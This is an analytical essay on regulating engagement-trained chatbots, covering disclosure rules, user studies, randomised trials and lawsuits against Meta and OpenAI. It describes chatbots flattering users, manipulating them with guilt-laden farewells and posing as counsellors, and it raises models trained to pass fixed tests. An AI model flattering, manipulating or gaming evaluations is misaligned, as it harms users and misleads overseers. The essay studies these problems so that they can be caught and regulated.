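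A general warning that a chatbot may agree with users when they are wrong also leaves them the hardest part, which is working out whether they are wrong in a given case. By contrast, a warning that it will argue for a particular policy tells them which claims to question. Recognising flattery may not be enough either, as Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research in which compliments influenced people who knew the praise was insincere.

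### Whether users recognise the tactics

Users would need warnings less if they could spot manipulative replies themselves. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies to the same message, one neutral and one containing a manipulative pattern, and asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

| Pattern | Share who recognised it |
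|---|---|
| Recommending particular brands unprompted | 91% |
| Posing as a licensed counsellor | 85% |
| Padding an answer to prolong the exchange | 56% |
| Excessive flattery | 50% |

Participants were good at spotting sales pitches and false credentials. They were much worse at spotting flattery and padding, which are closer to what training on approval or engagement might reward. They often mistook these for normal politeness or thoroughness. In another scenario, the chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication, and one participant found the reply heart-warming.

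People would probably recognise manipulation less often in everyday conversations. These participants could compare each manipulative reply with a neutral one, and the question gave them reason to be suspicious. They were also observers, and observers were less easily fooled in Campbell and Kirmani's experiments. All were between 18 and 29 and used chatbots regularly, so the percentages are weak evidence about children or older people. Some participants who recognised a tactic accepted it anyway because they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining.

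### What companies must disclose now

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies must design chatbots so that users learn they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*. Companies with older systems had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to generated content. This extension did not cover the chatbot notice, according to the Slovenian regulator's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

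In non-binding guidelines, the European Commission (2026) limits the exception for obvious cases to situations where there is almost no doubt that the user is talking to an AI. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough disclosure, nor is calling the chatbot an "assistant". One prominent notice before the conversation is usually enough. Companion chatbots are likely to need periodic reminders because users may become attached or dependent, although the Commission also warns that people stop noticing banners they see too often.

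According to the guidelines, the notice should help people decide how far to trust a chatbot. But the notice only has to reveal that the chatbot is artificial, and nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment already knew that. AI agents must also disclose whom they are acting for. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would extend this duty to some conflicts of interest.

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that all twelve laws require a clear notice that the user is talking to an AI. The laws differ mainly in when the notice must appear and what they add for minors. New York, California and Hawaii already enforce their laws, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Washington's law goes furthest because it requires companies to prevent chatbots from claiming to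 be human to any user. These laws are separate from New York's new ban on twelve features for minors.

California's law, Senate Bill 243, has applied since January 2026. Companies must tell adults that a chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was. They must always tell users they know to be minors, and at least every three hours they must repeat this and remind those users to take a break. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Legislators removed a stronger requirement to report how often chatbots themselves raised the subject of suicide.

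A reminder to take a break might help even if the words "this is AI" do not, because it interrupts the conversation and gives the user a chance to leave. None of the experiments above tested this.

### Four things a company could disclose

Besides telling users that a chatbot is an AI, a company could disclose who pays for the chatbot's recommendations, which measure its developers trained it to increase, or how strongly it influenced people in tests.

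| Disclosure | Existing duties | Evidence on users | Who can use it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is an AI | AI Act and twelve state laws | Little effect when people already know; a large effect on telephone sales | Users |
| Who pays, and for what | Advertising law, and the EU's rules on political advertising | Mixed | Users |
| The training signal | Some documentation duties under the AI Act | No direct test; warnings about sycophancy did little | Regulators and auditors |
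| Results of influence tests | A voluntary EU code for the most capable models | No direct test | Regulators and auditors |

Rules on naming a sponsor are easy to apply when a chatbot recommends products for a fee, because the payment is in the company's accounts. Users of a companion chatbot funded by subscriptions would learn nothing from such rules, because they already know that they are the ones paying. But they may not know that the company earns more if the chatbot makes them reluctant to leave.

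Disclosing a conflict of interest can also backfire. In experiments that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more if the estimates were high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate. A company that displays its warning might likewise feel freer to let its chatbot flatter people.

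### Showing regulators the training signal

Disclosing that "We trained this chatbot on user feedback" would give users almost no useful information, because it would be true of a great many chatbots, good and bad. A regulator could do more with the details of the training. Disclosing training objectives also avoids one of the main problems with disclosing trained persuasion, because the company knows which signals it rewarded even if it does not know what habits resulted.

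The AI Act already requires some of this. Under Annex XI, developers of general-purpose models must document what a model "is designed to optimise for", and authorities can ask to see the file. But this duty may not cover the companies that matter most. Under the European Commission's guidance, a firm that adapts somebody else's model generally takes on the duty only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training an existing model to keep users talking would take far less, and Chai's method of filtering finished drafts would not change the model.

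The EU's rules for social media suggest a way to close the gap. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters their recommender systems use to rank posts. According to the European Commission's guidelines, these systems mostly fall outside Article 50 of the AI Act because they do not converse with users. Legislators could require a similar explanation from companies that select or train a chatbot's replies.

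Companies will object that their training methods are trade secrets. They will sometimes be right, since the exact mixture of training signals may have taken years of experiments to find. American law also protects such secrets. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish the lists. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down the law because publication could destroy the value of the recipes without compensating the companies.

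That is a good argument against publishing everything, but a weaker one against showing it to a regulator in confidence. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.ai's developer, to explain how they made money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they tested for harm. The FTC can demand such information without accusing anyone of breaking the law, and it must protect trade secrets. Companies also can't easily argue that the general kind of signal they use is secret, since Meta's researchers and OpenAI have publicly described theirs.

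The objection that nobody could interpret the disclosure is harder to answer. In the worked example of the guilty goodbye, the same reward made guilt-laden replies either uncommon or almost universal, depending on the penalty for changing the model. A regulator who knew only the name of the reward signal could not have told these chatbots apart. The name can also mislead, since "human annotators" sounds safer than "session length", but Meta's annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were.

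A useful file would therefore contain examples as well as the names of the reward signals. An auditor could ask for the weight of each signal, the strength of the penalty, and the replies that became much more common during training. The auditor could read a few hundred of those replies without a theory of how the model works. If many were needy farewells, the auditor would have found the habit regardless of what the company called its reward.

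### Showing regulators the results of influence tests

Test results are closer to what a regulator wants to know, and companies that run randomised trials already have some. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, developers of the most capable models should assess the risk of harmful manipulation, among others, and report on it to the European Commission's AI Office. The code's definition of harmful manipulation focuses on large populations and important decision-makers, so a company could follow the code without measuring whether lonely people stay up late talking to its chatbot.

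Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured a shift of 12.6 points, but they deliberately chose 60 issues on which earlier chatbots had been especially persuasive. The same model would probably have scored lower on other issues. A company that chose its own issues could make its model look harmless, and its figures would not be comparable with a rival's. Regulators would have to specify the conversations, the groups of people and the measures, and results for vulnerable users would have to be reported separately.

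Developers could also train a model to do well on a fixed public test, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleaner while it lasted. Auditors could reduce this risk by keeping some test conversations secret, changing them regularly and checking the results against a sample of real chats. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures about purpose should be binding and auditable, since a company can misdescribe its aims.

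Publishing the results could put pressure on companies even if few users read them. After the United States began requiring food labels to list trans fats in 2006, many manufacturers changed their recipes. A company might similarly stop rewarding its model for longer sessions if it had to admit publicly that it did so. But political consultants and fraudsters could use a public ranking of persuasiveness to choose a model. It would be better to publish whether each chatbot prolongs unwanted conversations or flatters people into mistakes, and to give the full persuasion results only to regulators and auditors.

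## Would an effects-based standard work for trained models?

Regulators with results from influence tests still need a rule for when a result is bad enough to act on. Under an effects-based standard, a developer is responsible if its chatbot leads people into decisions they would not otherwise have made, or leaves them worse off, whatever tactic the chatbot used.

An effects-based standard suits trained persuasion because an authority can enforce it without listing tactics or proving that anyone intended them. It could act against the bland "one more thing" hook as easily as the guilt-laden goodbye, and against tactics that nobody has named yet. A company would gain nothing by replacing one hook with another that held people just as long. The standard would still allow a kind answer to a frightened patient.

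An effects-based standard is difficult to apply because nobody can observe what people would have done otherwise. Someone has to choose a comparison, decide which differences are harmful, and pay for the measurement.

### Compared with what?

Companies usually compare a new version of a chatbot with the current one, as Meta did with its social chatbots. This can hide a gradual change. Suppose 10% of users buy a subscription, and each new version raises that share by one percentage point. After ten versions the share has doubled to 20%, but no single comparison has shown a rise of more than one point.

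A company might prefer to compare its chatbot with no chatbot. A clingy companion would then pass the standard if lonely users felt slightly better with it than with nothing, even though they might feel better still with one that didn't discourage them from logging off at night.

The most useful baseline is the same model trained without the signal in question, because the comparison isolates the effect of the developer's choice to use that signal. For a system like Chai's, which picks the most engaging of several drafts, the company only has to switch the filter off. Other developers would have to repeat the last stage of training, which costs much less than building a new model.

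This baseline has two weaknesses. First, signals can interact, as OpenAI believes they did in the GPT-4o update, where each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company would need to test the model with each signal removed in turn and with all of them removed at once. Second, if a chatbot learned from novels to make users feel guilty for leaving, both versions would do it and the comparison would not reveal it. An authority would then need a different baseline, such as the same chatbot instructed to say goodbye politely.

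### Which effects count, and on whom?

Time spent is easy to measure but is poor evidence of harm, since people also stay for useful answers. People's decisions are better evidence, especially if they have already said what they want. For example, someone might say goodbye and still be chatting half an hour later.

Researchers can also test whether people stand by a decision, for example by offering subscribers a refund a month later. Some satisfied customers in both groups would take the money, but a difference in refund rates would still be informative.

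Regret is an imperfect measure too. A chatbot that flatters people may assure them that they chose well, and someone who has become dependent on a companion chatbot may not regret it. The researchers should therefore ask about regret outside the chat and include outcomes that do not depend on the user's opinion, such as hours of sleep or whether someone who asked a factual question ended up with the right answer.

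An average can also hide a serious effect on a few people. Suppose the signal raises the subscription rate from 10% to 20% among the 2% of users who are susceptible and has no effect on the rest. The overall rate rises only from 10% to 10.2%. A researcher would need about 356,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, but only about 200 in each group if the susceptible users could be identified beforehand. A test should therefore recruit extra people from groups likely to be susceptible, though it would still miss a group that nobody had thought of.

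### A trial with random assignment

Suppose a company that makes AI companions wants to reward its model for longer sessions. It trains two versions that differ only in that reward and randomly assigns new users to one or the other for eight weeks. Before the trial starts, it writes down which outcome matters most. Without that step, a company that measured 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% significance level would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, and could dismiss a real effect as a false alarm too.

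The company must also count everyone it originally assigned, including people who quit. Otherwise the results would leave out users whom a needy chatbot drove away, and the chatbot would look better liked than it was.

The results might look like this:

| | Without the signal | With the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Users assigned | 14,700 | 14,700 |
| Bought a subscription | 1,470 (10%) | 1,617 (11%) |
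| Bought one and later regretted it | 294 (2%) | 404 (2.75%) |

The signal produced 147 extra subscriptions and raised the number of regretted ones by 110. If it did not change how the other customers felt, about three-quarters of the extra customers regretted subscribing. If regretted subscriptions had risen only in proportion to total subscriptions, to 323, most of the extra customers would have been content, and the company could reasonably argue that the new version was better.

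A trial might harm some of the users who get the new version, so participants should know about the trial and agree to it, and the company should stop early if it finds serious harm. But without a trial, the company would probably release the new version to everybody.

### What one percentage point means

The trial needs so many people because the effect is small. The usual formula for the number in each group is

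n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the shares without and with the signal. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. For a rise from 10% to 11%, n is about 14,700. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the two shares, so detecting a rise half as large takes about four times as many people.

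If a million people use the chatbot, a one-percentage-point rise means 10,000 extra decisions. A regulator can act for all of those people at once, so it may well think the effect is worth pursuing.

An individual customer has a much weaker case. Without the signal, 100,000 of the million users would have subscribed, and with it 110,000 did. The chance that the signal made the difference for any one subscriber is therefore 10,000 in 110,000, or about 9%. Civil claimants usually have to show that their account is more likely than not to be true, so on these figures all 110,000 could lose, including the 10,000 who subscribed because of the signal. To win on statistics alone, they would need a signal that more than doubled the subscription rate, from 10% to over 20%. A claimant can do better with personal evidence, such as a transcript of the chatbot begging them to subscribe.

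A small developer that splits 5,000 users evenly between two groups can reliably detect a rise from 10% to 12.5%, but not to 11%. Its chatbot could therefore influence each user more than twice as strongly as a large company's before a test would reveal it, although only 125 users would be affected.

A very large company has the opposite problem. With a million people in each group, it could detect a rise of about 0.12 percentage points, and almost any change to a product has an effect of that size on something. Statistical significance therefore can't be the legal threshold. A regulator has to set a minimum effect size, preferably one that accounts for how many people the change affects and how much it harms them. The American unfairness test, under which a small harm to many people can be substantial, allows for this more easily than the EU requirement that a practice appreciably impair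 a person's decision.

The outcome also depends on who has to prove the case. Suppose the small developer finds no difference between its two groups of 2,500. The 95% confidence interval would still run from a fall of 1.7 points to a rise of 1.7 points. If an authority has to prove harm, the developer wins, and it has a reason to keep its tests small. If the developer has to show that any rise is below one point, it loses on the same data and has a reason to run a bigger test. It would need about 14,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing that any rise is below one point, assuming the signal had no effect.

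### What courts decided about Meta

American courts have recently dealt with similar questions about social media. The cases against Meta involve different legal theories, only some of which required showing an effect.

| Case | Decision | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles, March 2026 | A jury found both companies negligent in designing their platforms | $6 million in damages |
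| New Mexico against Meta, first phase, March 2026 | A jury found that Meta had broken the state's law on unfair practices by misleading people about safety | $375 million in civil penalties |
| New Mexico against Meta, second phase, August 2026 | A judge found that Meta's platforms had created a public nuisance | $567 million for treatment, prevention and related costs |
| States against Meta, federal court in Oakland, August 2026 | The parties settled during the trial, so there was no verdict | Up to $17 billion or $18 billion over ten years |

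The Los Angeles case shows that an individual can win without the statistics on which the imaginary subscribers' claims failed. In California, a claimant must show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and the jury could consider this woman's own history. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that in June Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused the companies a new trial. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the woman regardless of the content she saw there. Both companies said they would appeal.

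That distinction between design and content matters because federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's developer would find it harder to separate the two, because training affects the words the chatbot produces.

In New Mexico, the jury penalized Meta $375 million for misleading consumers (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). The second phase came closer to a test of effects, because Judge Bryan Biedscheid found Meta's platforms "a significant contributing cause" of a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers (Hendrix, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, 2026). Of the $567 million fund, $420 million is for treating young people (Ortutay and Yu, *Meta hit with half-billion fine, compared by judge to polluting factory*, 2026). The penalty and the fund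 total $942 million, while Meta's profit in 2025 was about $60 billion. Meta said it would appeal.

The judge still declined to order Meta to remove endless scrolling and autoplay. He thought changing features the whole industry uses was a job for legislators or the executive, that the order could put Meta at an unreasonable disadvantage to its competitors, and that it might conflict with free speech and the federal protection for platforms. He did limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, and ordered warnings and restrictions on AI chatbots, according to PBS. A court can therefore find that a design does harm and still have trouble choosing a remedy. With a trained model, it might at least order the company to stop using a particular training signal.

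The settlement is by far the largest of these sums, but it establishes nothing about effects because no court ruled on the states' claims that Meta had misled the public about the risks and designed features that drove compulsive use. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms, which include a two-hour daily limit for users under 18 that only a parent can lift, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., no like counts for minors, and an independent auditor. PPC Land reports that the court entered the agreement as a judgment the day it was announced.

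The attorneys general put Meta's settlement with the states at $17 billion or $17.1 billion, while Ortutay, Chan and Huamani's *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT WITH STATES* gives up to $18 billion. Meta pays the full amount only if TikTok and YouTube make similar concessions, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims*. Otherwise it pays about 70%, which News From The States calculates as $12.7 billion. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026) gives a similar ratio for that state, with $214 million guaranteed out of a maximum of $307 million.

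### The states' cases against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. No court has ruled on their allegations. The allegation most relevant to trained persuasion is that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it (People's Daily Online, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). The states also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona alleges that it sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents.

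OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young users, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) also reports the company's claim that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and mostly use it for things like learning and productivity. Even with that average, a few teenagers could be seriously overusing it. If 2% of teenagers spent five hours a day on it and the rest spent about nine minutes, the average would still be about 15 minutes.

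The states could prove that ChatGPT was too agreeable without proving that OpenAI "engineered" it to be. OpenAI has said it did not want the sycophancy of April 2025, but its intentions would matter much less under an effects-based standard. The most direct evidence would come from comparing the model trained with and without the thumbs-up signal.

However, the eight cases may not depend on ChatGPT's effects. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states rely on consumer protection law, as New Mexico did against Meta, so the question may be whether OpenAI told the truth about its product. According to the article, OpenAI will probably argue that the people who came to harm were in crisis before they opened ChatGPT, which raises the baseline problem again. Random assignment addresses this problem for a whole population, because people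 in crisis end up in both groups, but it cannot show what caused a particular person's harm.

Other states have chosen different legal theories. Florida sued OpenAI in June for negligence, product liability, and deceptive and unfair practices (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, 2026). California sued in November, alleging deceptive safety claims and public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). A nuisance claim is closer to an effects-based standard because the state has to connect the product to harm among the public.

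An effects-based standard may also be hard to apply once a product has changed. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the eight complaints may predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Testing the current product would provide little evidence about the older one. Unless OpenAI has kept the old models and can still run them, nobody will be able to measure what they did.

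### Agencies that ask for assessments

The Federal Trade Commission began in September 2025 by ordering companies, including Alphabet, Snap and xAI, to answer questions about their companion chatbots. The orders focused on children and teenagers. The commission asked how each company monitored negative effects before and after releasing a chatbot, so a company that had never measured them would have had to admit it.

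The European Commission has gone further with TikTok. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess the risks their services pose to users' physical and mental well-being, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. In preliminary findings in February 2026, the Commission said TikTok had not adequately assessed how endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations could harm users. It also said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. TikTok rejects the findings and can contest them before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

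This approach is easier to enforce than a pure test of effects. The Commission has to show only that there was a risk to assess and that the company did too little about it, not that TikTok made a particular teenager ill or cut the average user's sleep by 12 minutes. But compliance can become a matter of paperwork, and a company may file a thorough assessment of a feature it does not intend to change. The duty also applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it leaves out most companion apps.

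### Testing before release

Several AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out which model capabilities would require extra precautions. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. A model meets the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. OpenAI rated models on persuasion under its 2023 framework, but dropped the category in April 2025, the same month as the GPT-4o update, and said it would handle such risks through its rules on model behaviour and use.

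A persuasion threshold would probably not have stopped the GPT-4o update. These thresholds are about how well a model can change minds when someone uses it for that purpose, whereas the updated model flattered people without being asked. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues come closer to what a regulator needs because they also counted manipulative tactics that nobody had requested, but even then the researchers had given the model a hidden goal.

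The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar emphasis. It lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Developers who sign must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, evaluate the model before release, monitor it afterwards and, in many cases, bring in outside evaluators. The code's definition of manipulation focuses on large populations, but it also mentions long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, which fits trained persuasion quite well.

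Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. The underlying duties in the AI Act still apply to developers who refuse. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But like the Act's documentation duty, these duties often don't cover companies that adapt someone else's model.

### Making companies produce the evidence

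An effects-based standard could easily fail because companies hold the evidence and may be better off not looking for it. In the New Mexico case, Meta was liable partly because of what it knew. American school districts that are suing Meta said in a 2025 court filing that the company ran a study in 2020 in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and that Meta then halted the work. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. Whoever is right, a lawyer could reasonably conclude from such cases that it is safer not to run such studies.

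The remedy is to put companies at a legal disadvantage if they don't find out what effects their models have. A law could require companies above a certain size to run a trial before they use an engagement signal, and to keep the results, the training records and a working copy of each model they release. If a company had not run the trial, a court would presume that the signal caused the harm in question unless the company showed otherwise.

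American advertisers are already subject to a rule of this type, since they must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they publish it. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software and let a court presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. They cover medically recognised psychological harm, but not wasted time or subscriptions that people regret buying.

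Such a presumption would be hard on small developers, who could not run a trial of 29,400 people. They could avoid the duty by not rewarding engagement, or by using a tested model without retraining it. Small companies that had bought the same model and reward system could also pool their users for a trial.

Critics also point out that a signal can harm users before a trial proves it harmful. The trial takes three months, with eight weeks of use and another month before users are asked about regret, and a company may have replaced the model twice by then. Testing during a staged release reduces the harm. With a million users, only about 1.5% would be exposed to the new signal before anyone decided whether to extend it to the rest. This would slow companies down, which is a drawback when the change is an improvement.

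Companies can rig a trial by choosing cheerful participants, a short period or a harmless outcome to measure, so the regulator should set all three. A trial on ordinary users is harder to manipulate than a laboratory test, because a model can't easily detect which of its real users are in the trial. Outside researchers should also be able to check the data. The Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers a right to request data from the largest platforms, and legislators could extend that right to cover chatbots.

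None of this helps much with the rarest and worst outcomes. Suppose one user in 100,000 attempts suicide during a trial, and a training signal doubles that rate. A researcher would need about 2.4 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, and no regulator should wait for that many people to take part. A regulator would do better to ban replies that encourage suicide, as New York has done for minors, and search the transcripts for such replies.
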